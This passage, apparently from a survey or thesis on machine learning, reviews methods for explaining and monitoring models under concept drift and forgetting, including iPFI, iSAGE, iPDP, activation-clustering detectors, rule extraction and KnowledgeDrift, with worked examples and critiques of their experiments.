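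Trees have an advantage over formulas for comparing two snapshots. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a program can quickly check whether two trees compute the same function by inspecting their leaves, so a different order of splits need not cause a false alarm. Each tree still has its own translation error, so a real difference between the trees may not reflect a difference between the networks.

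An analyst using the tree I-Net cannot choose between old and current inputs. The I-Net was trained on networks that each learned from one fixed dataset, but the data change while an online-learning network is trained. If a relation vanishes from the I-Net's tree, the network may have forgotten it, or the I-Net may have given weight only to the recent data. Researchers could train two I-Nets on artificially drifted networks, computing the first one's loss on the earlier inputs and the second one's on the later inputs.

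Like the polynomial study, the tree study contains no drift experiment. Its results show how well a tree can describe a network without the network's data, but not whether successive trees can reveal adaptation or forgetting.

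## Feature importance and feature effects updated with the stream

A formula or tree that describes a network's whole function becomes harder to obtain and read as the number of input variables grows. An analyst can instead measure something narrower, such as how much the network relies on one variable or how its output changes when that variable changes. These measurements take so little computation that a program can update them with every observation.

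Fabian Fumagalli, Maximilian Muschalik, Barbara Hammer, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues have developed three incremental methods (hence the "i" in their names). iPFI and iSAGE measure the importance of features, meaning input variables, and iPDP plots a feature's effect as a curve. None of the methods uses a model's weights, so they apply to any kind of model, including neural networks and decision trees.

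### Averaging explanations over time

An explanation computed from a single observation is very noisy. Averaging over thousands of observations removes most of the noise, but repeating the whole calculation after every update would mean running the network thousands of times per step. All three methods reuse their earlier results through exponential smoothing:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × current value.

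The current value comes from the newest observation and the current network. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly earlier results fade. With α = 0.001, results from the old network still carry 37% of the weight 1,000 observations after a sudden change, and 5% after 3,000. With α = 0.01, their weight falls to the same percentages after 100 and 300 observations.

A smoothed explanation therefore describes a mixture of past versions of the network. Suppose the effect of sunshine in the toy electricity forecaster switches from −10 to +10 euros. With α = 0.001, the smoothed effect climbs slowly towards +10 and passes zero after about 690 observations. An analyst who checked then would wrongly conclude that sunshine had no effect on the forecast, although it had one both before and after the switch.

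A larger α shortens this delay but leaves more noise. If the values from single observations are independent with variance σ², the smoothed estimate has variance of about σ²α/(2 − α). A plain average of N values has the same variance when α = 2/(N + 1), so α = 0.001 gives about as much smoothing as an average over 2,000 observations, and α = 0.01 as much as one over 200. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in a test on electricity data. The right choice depends on how often the stream delivers observations, because 1,000 observations take about six weeks to arrive at one per hour and almost three years at one per day.

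### iPFI and permutation importance

The permutation importance of a variable is the rise in a model's error when someone replaces that variable's values with values from other observations and leaves everything else unchanged:

importance of x_j = E|f(x with x_j replaced) − y| − E|f(x) − y|.

If the network ignores the variable, replacing its value has no effect, so the importance is zero. Suppose the toy forecaster is correct for both kinds of hour and half of all hours are sunny. A randomly drawn replacement differs from the true value half the time, and the forecast is then wrong by 10 euros, so the importance of sunshine is 5 euros.

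Fumagalli and colleagues work out an exact example using agrawal, a program that generates synthetic loan applications for tests of drift. Under one of its rules, an applicant's class depends on whether their salary falls within a range that differs between three age groups. Replacing the salaries at random would raise a perfect classifier's error rate from zero to 47%. Replacing the ages instead would raise it to 34%.

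The usual calculation shuffles a whole column of a fixed dataset. A stream has no fixed dataset, so iPFI spreads the work over time. For each new observation and each variable, it does the following:

1. Draw a past observation from a small store and copy its value of the variable into the new input.
2. Run the current network on the altered input and on the original one, and subtract the original error from the altered error.
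3. Add the difference to the running average.
4. Update the store.

The network then trains on the observation. Each variable requires one extra run of the network, and all variables can share a single run on the original input.

The store can use uniform or geometric sampling. With uniform sampling, every past observation is equally likely to supply the replacement value. With geometric sampling, each new observation overwrites a randomly chosen old one in a store of fixed size. In a store with 100 places, an observation has a 37% chance of surviving the next 100 updates and a 5% chance of surviving 300. Geometric sampling therefore discards old inputs at an exponential rate, in addition to the fading of old results in the running average.

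### Bias and variance of iPFI

Fumagalli and colleagues first analyse a fixed model on data that do not drift. Because iPFI's running average starts at zero, it underestimates every importance by a fraction (1 − α)^n after n observations. With α = 0.001, this bias is 37% after 1,000 observations, and it fades as more arrive. The remaining variance is at most of order α + 1/L for geometric sampling, where L is the size of the store, and of order −α log α for uniform sampling.

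For a model that keeps learning, they prove a bound on the bias:

|expected iPFI − true importance| ≤ δ + δ_j + a term that fades over time.

Here δ is a limit on the function distance between the current model and any earlier version since the start, and δ_j is the corresponding limit when random values replace x_j. The bound is useful while the network has hardly changed. After a large change it permits a large bias, just when an analyst most needs the explanation. The proofs also assume that all observations come from the same distribution, so they do not cover drift.

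The evidence under drift is experimental. The experiments in the 2022 version used adaptive random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on the answer. An adaptive random forest runs ADWIN on its trees' errors and replaces trees that have become unreliable.

In one experiment on agrawal, the class depended on age and salary for the first 10,000 observations, and on age and education afterwards. The importance scores changed accordingly, and Fumagalli and colleagues write that iPFI detected the shift instantly. This can only refer to the start of the shift, because with their α of 0.001, the scores take a few thousand observations to reach their new values.

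The forest also relied on the applicant's commission, which the rule does not use. Commission depends directly on salary in these data, so the forest could use it as a partial substitute for salary. iPFI correctly showed this reliance because it describes the learned function, not the target function.

In another experiment, the choice of store strongly affected iPFI's scores after a change in the data. Halfway through a stream of electricity prices, the experimenters swapped the values of the most important variable with those of a randomly chosen one. They compared iPFI with ordinary permutation importance, recomputed at intervals, by scaling the scores to between 0 and 1 and adding up the differences over all variables. The median difference stayed at 0.037 after the swap with geometric sampling, but rose from 0.041 to 0.353 with uniform sampling. The uniform store still held values from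 before the swap, so iPFI tested the forest on combinations that no longer occurred.

The elec2 stream contains electricity data from New South Wales, like the data Gama and colleagues used to test DDM. Fumagalli and colleagues observed that a forest's importance scores changed clearly as it adapted to a drift in elec2, while its performance did not visibly change. This directly supports the argument for inspecting the learned function, although nobody knows the true relation behind elec2.

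### iSAGE and shared credit

Permutation importances do not add up to a meaningful total. Suppose the price is 40 euros when it is both dark and calm, and 20 euros otherwise, and that darkness and calm each occur half the time, independently. A forecaster that always predicts the mean price of 25 euros has a mean squared error of 75. A perfect forecaster has an error of zero, and permuting either variable raises its error to 100. The two importances therefore add up to 200, although knowing both variables removes an error of only 75.

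SAGE divides the 75 between the variables. It starts from the mean prediction, reveals the variables one at a time, and credits each with the resulting reduction in error. Daylight reduces the error by 25 if it comes first, because the wind is still unknown, and by 50 if it comes second. Its credit is the average over both orders, 37.5, and the wind gets the same. With more variables, SAGE averages over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain.

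*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) computes these credits in a stream. For each new observation, it draws one random order of the variables and reveals the observation's true values in that order. At each step, it fills in the unrevealed variables with sampled values and averages the network's outputs over several samples. Each variable's credit then enters a running average. With 29 variables and 10 samples, this takes about 290 runs of the network per observation, far more than iPFI needs.

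The result depends on how iSAGE samples values for the hidden variables. The interventional version draws them from a geometric store, as iPFI does, and ignores the values of the revealed variables, which can create impossible inputs. The observational version draws only values that fit the revealed ones. It trains an additional decision tree for each variable to predict that variable from the others, and keeps a small store of recent values in every leaf.

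Muschalik and colleagues compared the two versions on agrawal, where applicants with a salary above 75,000 receive no commission. The interventional version assigned importance to commission because the forest used it, while the observational version assigned it almost none because salary already supplied the information. The researchers leave the choice of version to the user, since both results can be useful.

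The interventional version seems better for inspecting a learned function. If salary and commission were no longer related, the forest's reliance on commission would start to cause errors, and the observational scores would have given no warning.

The theorems for iSAGE apply only to fixed models and stable data. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to the true SAGE values as the numbers of samples and observations grow, with a variance of order α. To test iSAGE under change, the researchers trained six small forests on different agrawal rules, froze them and computed their SAGE values directly. They then switched between the forests, along with their matching data, at random times. For comparison, a sliding-window method recomputed the values from the last 1,000 observations at regular intervals. The reported figures are mean squared errors against the directly computed values.

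| Average time between switches | iSAGE | Sliding window, same computation | Sliding window, 20 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 observations | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 observations | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 observations | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The sliding window did worse because, after each switch, it tested the new forest on observations from the old rule. iSAGE tests each model only on data from the same period. This is an advantage for tracking drift, but a test for forgetting requires testing a new model on old data, which iSAGE does not do.

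### iPDP and the moving grid

Importance scores measure how much a variable matters but not in which direction it changes the output. Partial dependence shows the direction. The partial dependence of a model on x_j at the value v is its average output when someone sets x_j to v in every observation:

PD_j(v) = E[f(x with x_j set to v)].

Plotting this average against v gives a curve. For the toy forecaster a + b·s, the curve goes from a in dark hours to a + b in sunny ones. This is a drop of 10 euros while the forecaster has the right rule, and the curve is flat once the forecaster has lost the discount for sunny hours.

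An ordinary partial dependence curve with 10 points and 1,000 observations requires 10,000 runs of the network. Muschalik and colleagues reduce this to 10 runs per update in iPDP:

1. Find the range of recent values of the variable, and place m evaluation points at equal distances across it.
2. Take the newest observation, insert each of the m values in turn, and run the current network on all m versions.
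3. Add each output to the running average for the height of the corresponding point on the curve.
4. Add each evaluation point to a running average for that point's horizontal position.
5. Before plotting, divide the heights and positions by 1 − (1 − α)^t, which corrects for starting at zero.

Both coordinates of every point on the curve therefore move. When virtual drift brings in a new range of inputs, the curve moves to that range and the old range disappears from the plot. Muschalik and colleagues intend this, because they want the plot to show the effect over the current range.

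While the curve is sliding, it can be wrong even if the network has not changed. Suppose a network computes x² exactly, and the input range narrows from [0, 1] to [0, 0.2]. The rightmost evaluation point moves from 1 to 0.2. With α = 0.001, after another 1,000 observations the plotted point is at x = 0.49 with a height of 0.39, but the correct height there is 0.24. The plotted height is an average of the old value at 1 and the new value at 0.2, which is correct only if the function is a straight line between them.

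The theorems reflect this limitation, and only one result covers drift. In a changing stream, the expected height of each point before the correction in step 5 is a weighted average of past partial dependence values, with more weight on recent ones. Each value is computed with the model and evaluation point of its time. For a fixed model and stable data, the corrected curve is exact on average if the evaluation points stay in place, or if the function is nearly straight over the interval in which each point moves. In the second case, the probability of an error above any given size is of order α.

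A partial dependence curve is also an average over the other variables, so opposite effects can cancel. In the earlier example from Hinder and colleagues, the label is positive when two inputs have the same sign. If both signs are equally common, the curve for either input is flat, although the classifier depends entirely on both. Plotting a separate line for each observation would reveal that dependence, but iPDP averages the lines as they arrive.

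### Alarms from a stream of explanations

Each method turns the data stream into a stream of explanations, which a drift detector can monitor. Muschalik and colleagues tried this with iPDP on elec2, using an adaptive random forest of ten trees and α = 0.001. They reduced each ten-point curve to one number measuring how far its points deviate from their mean, then ran ADWIN on these numbers.

They show the curve for one variable, the electricity price in the neighbouring state of Victoria, at three of the alarms:

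- After 22,293 observations the curve was flat. The Victorian price had been recorded as zero for roughly the first 20,000 observations, so the forest could not have learned anything from it.
- After 35,893 observations the curve was U-shaped.
- After 43,957 observations it was nearly a straight line, over a wider range of prices.

This description of what the forest had learned could not have come from an error rate. The alarms are less impressive, because a simple check on the column would have shown that the Victorian price was no longer zero. The three alarms are also a selection, so they do not show how often ADWIN raised a false alarm.

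ADWIN may raise many such false alarms, because its guarantee assumes that the monitored values are independent. Consecutive values of a smoothed explanation are almost identical, since 99.9% of each one comes from its predecessor. The sequence can therefore rise or fall slowly by chance and resemble a real change. With iPFI, an analyst could avoid most of this problem by running ADWIN on the unsmoothed differences in error.

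*From XAI to MLOps* (2024) presents a drift detector that compares partial dependence curves between training and test data, and its alarms depended strongly on the model. For logistic regression it raised none, although other detectors reported changes in the same tests. The paper suggests this was because the logistic regression curves hardly differed between the two sets. For a decision tree, it raised one alarm at 10 batches and eight at 30. If an explanation monitor raises no alarm, the data may still have drifted, and the model may have failed to adapt.

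### An effect that changes sign

Muschalik and colleagues designed a synthetic stream to show what importance scores leave out. Each observation has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and its class depends on whether

Z = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

lies above a threshold. At first β₁ is 1 and β₂ is −0.5, so a higher X₁ makes class 1 more likely. After 20,000 observations the two coefficients change places, and X₁ now makes class 1 less likely. The inputs exchange their distributions at the same time, so the mean of X₁ moves from 100 to 200.

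The learner was a Hoeffding adaptive tree, a decision tree that grows and revises its splits as observations arrive. Its iPDP curve for X₁ moved to the new range and changed from rising to falling. The iPFI importance scores also changed in response to the drift, so a detector could have used them to raise an alarm, but they did not show that the effect had reversed.

The experiment's settings suggest why. The contribution of X₁ to the variance of Z falls from 20 to 10, while that of X₂ rises from 10 to 20. An analyst who saw only the importance scores would probably conclude that the learner now relied less on X₁ and more on X₂, which is correct but omits the most important fact about the change.

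The score that Muschalik and colleagues monitored on elec2 has the same weakness, because a rising curve and its mirror image deviate equally from their means. However, the smoothed curve flattens for a while during a sudden reversal, so ADWIN might detect the temporary dip in the score. Monitoring the height of each point separately would be safer, but it would mean tracking more sequences and getting more false alarms.

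A stable importance ranking is weak evidence that a model is working properly. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model that predicts a flue gas measurement. The researchers updated the model with three transfer learning methods, using batches of five and eight days, and computed importance with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The ranking stayed nearly the same after every update, although the data showed both concept drift and data drift. Secondary air temperature remained the most important variable throughout.

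The study interprets this as a sign that the models were stable and captured the process. That may be right, but the ranking would look the same if the temperature's effect had reversed or the model had failed to adapt. Partial dependence curves from before and after each update could have shown whether the effect had changed.

### Tests on neural networks

Most of these results come from decision trees and forests. An adaptive random forest can respond to drift by replacing a whole tree, whereas a neural network has to adjust weights that many inputs share. The methods use only a model's inputs, outputs and errors, so one that tracks a forest correctly should also track a network. But experiments on forests do not show what the explanations look like while a network is forgetting.

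| Method | Models in the drift experiments | Neural networks trained on a stream | Test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPFI | Forests, single trees and a neural network | One, on elec2 | None |
| iSAGE | Forests, single trees and a neural network | One, on simulated sensor faults | None |
| iPDP | Forests and a single tree | None | None |

Only the journal version of *Incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI)* includes a neural network. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, and a forest on elec2 to show that iPFI works with different kinds of model. Nobody knows which variables should matter in elec2 at each moment, so the result cannot show whether the network had adapted correctly.

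The iSAGE experiment is more informative because the experimenters knew what caused the change. They simulated 29 pressure sensors in a water network and made sensors fail after 2,160 and 6,840 observations. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on the readings with one gradient step per observation. The 29 readings had to pass through a layer of only three units, so the network could reproduce them well only by learning how the sensors normally relate to each other.

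iSAGE divided the autoencoder's error among the sensors, and Muschalik and colleagues report that the faulty sensor was easy to identify from the scores. This is useful for maintenance, and it needs no labels because the input is also the target. However, the scores located a change in the data. The experimenters did not examine whether the autoencoder still represented the normal relation between the sensors after training on faulty readings, which would have been a test of forgetting.

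The only neural network tested with iPDP predicted house prices in California and was not trained further as the data streamed through it. Its iPDP curve for longitude was almost identical to the ordinary partial dependence curve, which confirms that the running average works for a network that does not change.

### Recent inputs and forgetting

All three methods favour recent data. The running average gives old results less and less weight, the geometric store replaces old inputs with new ones, and iPDP's grid follows the current range. This makes the methods suitable for studying drift but poorly suited to detecting forgetting. A user studying drift wants to understand how the model now behaves on current inputs, and does not need impossible or outdated ones.

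During a long dark season, the geometric store soon contains only dark hours. Replacing one hour's value of s with another's then changes nothing, so the importance of sunshine falls to zero. As with a tree refitted to current inputs, this happens whether the toy forecaster has kept its rule for sunny hours or lost it. The iPDP grid shrinks to the single value s = 0, so the curve also gives no information about sunny hours.

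Old reference inputs would solve this problem for iPFI. If half of the stored values came from sunny hours, the importance of sunshine would be 5 euros for a forecaster that had kept the rule and zero for one that had lost it. Uniform sampling keeps such values much longer than geometric sampling, so it would be better for detecting forgetting, although it performed badly in the drift experiment.

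An old store would not be enough for iSAGE, because the credits for each observation add up to the difference between the error of the mean prediction and the error of the full prediction, and both errors are zero during the dark season. iSAGE would have to compute its credits on old observations with their old labels, which would still have to be valid.

Keeping the grid fixed is enough for iPDP to reveal forgetting. When the x² learner replaced its curve with the line 0.2x − 0.0067, its outputs on the current range changed by at most 0.0067, which would be nearly invisible on a moving grid. On a fixed grid from 0 to 1, the value at x = 1 would drop from 1 to 0.19. Partial dependence does not use labels, so a fixed grid would work even if the old labels were lost or no longer valid.

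A fixed grid of ten points also takes little space, because an analyst stores only ten positions and ten heights per variable. The analyst keeps no individual records, which could help where privacy rules forbid keeping old data. However, the new curve would combine old values of one variable with current values of all the others, and some of these combinations may never occur. In a real electricity forecaster, for example, a high solar output from July could be combined with other values from a December night. The network was never trained on such combinations, so its output for them could change without any loss of useful knowledge.

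Stored observations avoid most of this problem, because their other variables come from the same period. An analyst could save 500 of them and compute the curve from scratch for both snapshots, without smoothing. A curve with ten points takes 5,000 runs of each network per variable. That is too many for every update of a fast stream, but easy to do once a day for a small network. The three papers on iPFI, iSAGE and iPDP do not include tests of these changes.

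*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) presents TRIPODD, a drift detector that identifies the variables involved. It keeps a window of old observations, a window of new ones, and a model trained on the old ones. For each variable, it measures how much adding that variable to a group of others reduces the model's error in each window. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two windows' reductions over all groups, multiplied by the number of observations in a window. TRIPODD sets the alarm threshold by repeatedly mixing the two windows at random and recording how large the statistic becomes by chance.

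Panda and colleagues tested TRIPODD on ten synthetic and five real datasets and report that it detected drift about as well as leading methods that do not identify which variables are involved. Each comparison uses the same model on different data, so TRIPODD detects changes in the world that affect the model. To look for forgetting, one could instead compare two snapshots of the network on the same old window of data and find the variables that the newer snapshot uses less. This variant would need labelled old observations and, like TRIPODD, a way to sample groups of variables when there are many.

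Other researchers explain drift without reference to a particular predictive model. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) treats time as a random variable and defines drift as a statistical dependence between the data and time. Such an explanation could complement a partial dependence curve. If the drift involved only the gas price, but the network's curve for sunshine had become flat, forgetting would be a more plausible explanation than adaptation. However, data from a dark season alone would not be enough to tell the two apart.

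## Activations, weight changes and extracted rules in deep classifiers

Formulas and effect curves suit networks with at most a few dozen input variables. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and a cubic polynomial in that many variables can have about 4.8 billion terms. A curve for a single pixel would also mean little, because an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Researchers therefore often monitor image classifiers by recording activations (the outputs of hidden units for a given input), tracking the weights during training, or translating activations into logical rules.

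### Shifted activations and changed functions

Suppose a hidden unit in an electricity forecaster outputs 1 in sunny hours and 0 in dark ones. Its average activation is 0.5 when half of all hours are sunny and falls to 0 in a dark season. If the network has stopped learning, the average has shifted only because the inputs have changed, and the network still makes the same forecast for the same inputs.

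In a network that keeps learning, new weights can shift the activations too. An analyst who has kept a snapshot can separate the two effects. Let h_s and h_t be a unit's activation in the snapshot and in the current network, and let P_s and P_t be the inputs at those two times. Then

E_{P_t}[h_t] − E_{P_s}[h_s] = (E_{P_t}[h_t] − E_{P_t}[h_s]) + (E_{P_t}[h_s] − E_{P_s}[h_s]).

The first bracket compares two networks on the same inputs, and the second compares one network on two sets of inputs. In a frozen network the first bracket is always zero, so any shift in activations comes only from the inputs. Adaptation and forgetting are changes in the network, so they can occur only in a network that is still learning.

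A shift in hidden activations does not prove that the function has changed, because later weights can compensate for it. When only the final layer learns, the classifier's outputs can also change while the hidden activations for a given image stay the same. The analyst therefore still has to compare outputs to tell whether the function has changed.

### Clustering activations to find a new class

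Image streams often introduce a class that the network has never learned, a change researchers call concept evolution. An ordinary classifier assigns images of the new class to classes it already knows, sometimes with high confidence.

*DeepStreamCE* (2020) looks for new classes in the activations. It compresses them with an autoencoder and passes the result to MCOD, a clustering method for streams. MCOD treats a point as an outlier if fewer than k other points lie within a radius R of it. Images of a new class should be outliers because they should land far from earlier images, whereas images of a known class should land near earlier images of that class.

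The experiments used two well-separated groups of CIFAR-10 classes, transport and animals. DeepStreamCE outperformed OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" answer to a trained classifier. The results depended heavily on R and k, and the researchers expected that better values could catch more of the new images with only a few more false alarms. They left less separated classes, concept drift and larger networks to later work. Trucks are easy to tell from cats, so the result shows that the approach can work but not how well it would distinguish a new breed of dog.

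*A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation* (Chambers, 2024) develops the idea into three systems and tests them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

- DeepStreamOS labels outliers as "unknown". Its F1-score, which combines the share of outliers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 2% to 30% higher than those of other leading methods, and it ran 5 to 100 times faster.
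- AdaDeepStream detects new classes and then adapts the network, using few true labels. Its accuracy was 27% higher than that of the next best adaptation method.
- DeepStreamEnsemble takes activations from several hidden layers to detect concept drift, and also adapts the network. It outperformed other drift detectors by 8% to 46% on F1-score, and other combined systems by 5% to 20% on accuracy.

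The last two systems change the network, so they could in principle show adaptation and forgetting. Chambers names forgetting as one of the main difficulties, because a network can lose old classes while learning new ones. But the headline results measure accuracy and speed. Higher accuracy on a mixed stream may mean the network learned the new classes faster, kept the old ones better, or both.

### Separating new classes from drift

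A maintainer needs to add a label when a new class appears, but needs fresh examples of an existing label when a known class changes. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, try to distinguish the two cases without labels.

Their detector reduces each image's activations in one hidden layer to their distance from a base point. For every class, it computes the average activation of each unit over the training images, then sets the base point by doubling the averages of the most active units and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose a class has average activations of 4 and 1 in a layer of two units. The base point is (8, 1), and a typical image lies at a distance of 4. The distance rises to 5 if the strong unit's activation falls from 4 to 3, but only to 4.12 if the weak unit's activation rises from 1 to 2. The distance responds mainly to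 the units that are most active for that class.

For each batch of new images that the network assigns to the class, the detector proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the distances and set aside the largest 20%, along with the corresponding part of the training distances.
2. Compare the remaining distances with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If they differ, report concept drift.
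3. If they do not differ, repeat the test with all the distances. If they differ now, report a new class.

Images of a new class should lie unusually far from the base point, so they should account for the large distances and leave the other distances unchanged. Drift in the known class should shift the whole distribution of distances.

The 20% cut is a guess about how many new images the batch contains. If 40% of the batch belonged to a new class, half of those images would remain after the cut and make up a quarter of what was left, so the detector might report concept drift. Shang and colleagues therefore advise choosing the cut to suit the expected share of new images, which a maintainer may not know.

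On synthetic data, the detector was about 100 times faster than four established tests for changes in distribution and found artificial drift more often in most settings. It sometimes ranked second at detecting new classes. The researchers also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and monitored layers of 1,024 and 512 units. They simulated drift by blurring the test images and novelty by adding images from categories left out of training. They describe the detector's accuracy as high compared with the other methods.

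Blurring a picture of a cat does not change its label, so the experiment tested virtual drift, although the paper defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If people redefined the categories but the images stayed the same, a frozen network's activations would too, and the detector could not respond. Lamaakal and colleagues proved that unlabelled images cannot be used to determine which labelling rule is in force. Their theorem also applies to activations, because a frozen network computes them from the images alone.

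### Rules that explain a drift

An alarm based on distances does not describe what has changed in the images. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025) try to describe this change. They assume that another method has already detected the drift and identified the affected images.

A network was trained to classify the gender of people in photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 faces with 40 labelled attributes such as "wearing lipstick" or "big nose". The training data excluded all photographs of men with earrings. The network was 98% accurate on ordinary images and 89% accurate on about 1,400 images of men with earrings.

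The rule extraction method builds a table of which attributes are present in each training image, then fits a decision tree to the network's predictions. Each path through the tree is a rule. One rule classifies a person with earrings, a beard and no lipstick as not male. Every other rule that includes earrings leads to the same classification. With at most five levels of splits, the tree matched the network's predictions on about 90% of images.

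The researchers also counted how often each attribute appeared in the rule that decided an image's class. The presence of earrings was part of the rule for all the drifted images but only 19% of ordinary ones, which points to the true cause.

The published rules nevertheless describe the network badly on the drifted images they were meant to explain. These images all show men with earrings, so the rules classify every one as not male. The network classified 89% of them as male, so it agreed with the rules on only about 11%. As in the credit-default case, fidelity measured on one set of inputs did not carry over to another.

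This can happen because no man in the training data wore earrings, so a split on earrings separates women perfectly, whatever the network uses to recognise them. The tree may have found the gap that the experimenters made in the data. The network's extra errors suggest that earrings, or something that goes with them, did influence it, but were far from enough to decide its answer.

These rules also depended on perfect knowledge of the attributes, taken from human labels. In practice, a program would have to infer the attributes from the network's activations. Basci and colleagues tested two such programs. One matches each attribute with the internal filter whose activation correlates with it best, and the other trains a small additional network. On ordinary images they were right about earrings 76% and 83% of the time. On the drifted images both scored zero, missing every earring. The researchers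 attribute this to the small size of men's earrings, which convolution can easily blur away. The small network was also trained on data with no men in earrings, so it may have learned that men do not wear them.

The network stayed fixed throughout, so the rules concern unfamiliar inputs rather than adaptation or forgetting. To adapt the method to detect these changes, an analyst could save a few thousand photographs with labelled attributes, let the network learn from photographs of men with earrings, and extract rules from snapshots taken before and after. If the rule about earrings disappeared, the network would probably have adapted, provided that each set of rules matched its snapshot's outputs on the saved photographs.

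### Retraining one layer as a drift detector

Wang (2024), in *Concept drift detection using machine learning in data stream*, uses a network that does learn from the stream. The method, called model-centric detection, monitors weights instead of errors or activations:

1. Train a network on data from before any drift, then copy it.
2. In the copy, freeze every hidden layer except the last.
3. Train the copy on each new labelled observation, and record the average of the last hidden layer's weights.
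4. Flag a possible drift when this average moves outside its usual range.
5. Declare a drift after ten flags in a row.

Freezing most of the network reduces the computation each update needs, and requiring ten flags filters out brief disturbances. Wang tested versions with two kinds of network on six datasets, including the artificial streams SEA, SINE and AGRAWAL but no image benchmark. On sudden and incremental drift, both versions ranked ahead of the competing detectors on average and raised alarms closest to the true start of the drift.

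The alarm rule as printed poses problems for anyone reproducing this method. Wang computes the standard deviation of the average weight w̄ as √(w̄(1 − w̄)/N), the same form DDM uses for an error rate. An error rate always lies between 0 and 1, but an average weight can be negative, and the square root then has no real value. Wang also refers to a limit of three standard deviations, but the printed algorithm omits the factor of three. Taken literally, its comparisons would flag every observation, so the experiments presumably used a different version.

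Averaging the weights can also hide changes, because opposite changes cancel. Like Wang's copy, the toy electricity forecaster learns the weights of a single layer, here on two fixed features. If its weights move from a = 20 and b = 0 to a = 30 and b = −10, which is correct for both kinds of hour, their average stays at 10. If they move to a = 30 and b = 0, the average rises to 15. The detector would miss the better update and flag the other one. The alarm also would not show whether the forecaster had forgotten or adapted, because the forecaster's weights are the same in both cases.

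Weights can still reveal a change that barely affects the error. When the x² learner settled on a straight line, its stream error hardly changed, but the average of its three coefficients fell from 0.33 to 0.06. A detector like Wang's might have responded, but it would have wrongly reported concept drift, since the relation between inputs and target had not changed. Like the distance between weights, the average does not show how the function changed.

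Wang's copy is used only for detection. If another network makes the predictions and updates all its layers, that network can forget things that the copy has kept because most of the copy's weights are frozen.

### Forgetting inside a convolutional network

*Visual Analytics on Network Forgetting for Task-Incremental Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowledgeDrift, a system that shows how a convolutional network forgets an old task as it learns later ones. Each task keeps its own final layer, so any forgetting must come from changes in the shared layers.

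For every filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern across the image), the system measures how much its activations reveal about the correct labels of the old task:

ΔI = MI(A; y) − MI(A*; y).

A and A* are the filter's activations in the original and current networks, y is the true label, and MI is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. If two classes are equally common, a filter that is active for exactly one of them provides one bit of information, while a filter whose activity is unrelated to the classes provides none. A positive ΔI means the filter has lost information about the old task.

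Li and colleagues chose this measure because similarity between old and new activations cannot show whether a change is harmful. Suppose a filter that was active only for cats becomes active only for dogs. Its activations have changed completely, but they still distinguish the two classes perfectly, so ΔI is zero. The old final layer would now map them to the wrong classes, but retraining it might restore the lost accuracy. If the filter's activations had instead become unrelated to both classes, retraining the final layer could not recover the information they used to carry.

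One study compared three training methods on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy was 74.65% with ordinary training, 84.24% with A-GEM and 83.18% with ERRingBuffer, the latter two being methods designed to reduce forgetting. With all three, deeper layers tended to lose more information about the first task than layers near the input, although some deep filters gained information under A-GEM. Each method ran with a single random seed, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

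In another test, a network learned 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, each with five classes. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth stages of training, the number of forgotten images from the fourteenth task stayed nearly the same, but the wrong answers changed considerably. At the eighteenth stage, the network misclassified as rabbits many images that it had previously assigned to various other classes. Training was still changing how the network classified old images, which could not be seen from accuracy alone. This does not mean the network was losing more useful knowledge, since it was already misclassifying those images.

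KnowledgeDrift has no automatic alarm. An analyst chooses a task, usually because its accuracy has fallen, and examines it in several linked displays. Like the forgetting score, the analysis requires old images with valid labels. For the five CIFAR-10 tasks, grouping the forgotten images by likely cause took about 4 hours and computing mutual information took about 4.5 hours, so KnowledgeDrift is better suited to investigating a problem afterward than to continuous monitoring. Researchers can go further by tracking individual internal features across training, including features that span several units.

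### When unlabelled activations are still useful

The table sorts the methods by whether the monitored network learns, which determines what its internal signals can reveal.

| Method | Signal | What triggers an alarm | Does the network learn during monitoring? | What the tests concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStreamCE | Clustered activations | Activations far from known clusters | No | New classes |
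| Shang and colleagues | Distances between activations and a base point | Two statistical tests | No | Blurred images and new classes |
| Basci and colleagues | Rules about visible attributes | None, another method must detect the drift | No | An unfamiliar combination of attributes |
| Chambers's two adapting systems | Activations | A detector for new classes or drift | Yes | Detection, and accuracy after adaptation |
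| Wang | Average weight of one layer | Ten flags in a row | Yes, in one layer | Concept drift |
| Li and colleagues | Information about old labels in each filter | None, an analyst chooses a task | Yes | Forgetting |

By this test, half of the methods cannot detect adaptation or forgetting. Monitoring a frozen network's activations is still useful because it can warn users that the network is receiving unfamiliar images before anyone has labelled them. Users can then stop relying on the network's answers and decide which images to label first.

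The alarm can also help prevent forgetting. ODIN stores a copy of its classifier only after the loss rises, which may be too late. An alarm based on activations could come before the first update on the new images, in time to save a snapshot and a set of reference inputs. Clusters that stop receiving images also show which classes have disappeared from the stream, and the network is most likely to forget those classes.

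Monitoring a network that does not change helps separate changes in the inputs from the effects of learning. An online-learning classifier can run alongside a frozen copy of itself, whose activations respond only to the inputs. If the copy's activations stay stable while the two networks' outputs on the same images diverge, the updates caused the divergence. The comparison requires one extra run of the network per image.

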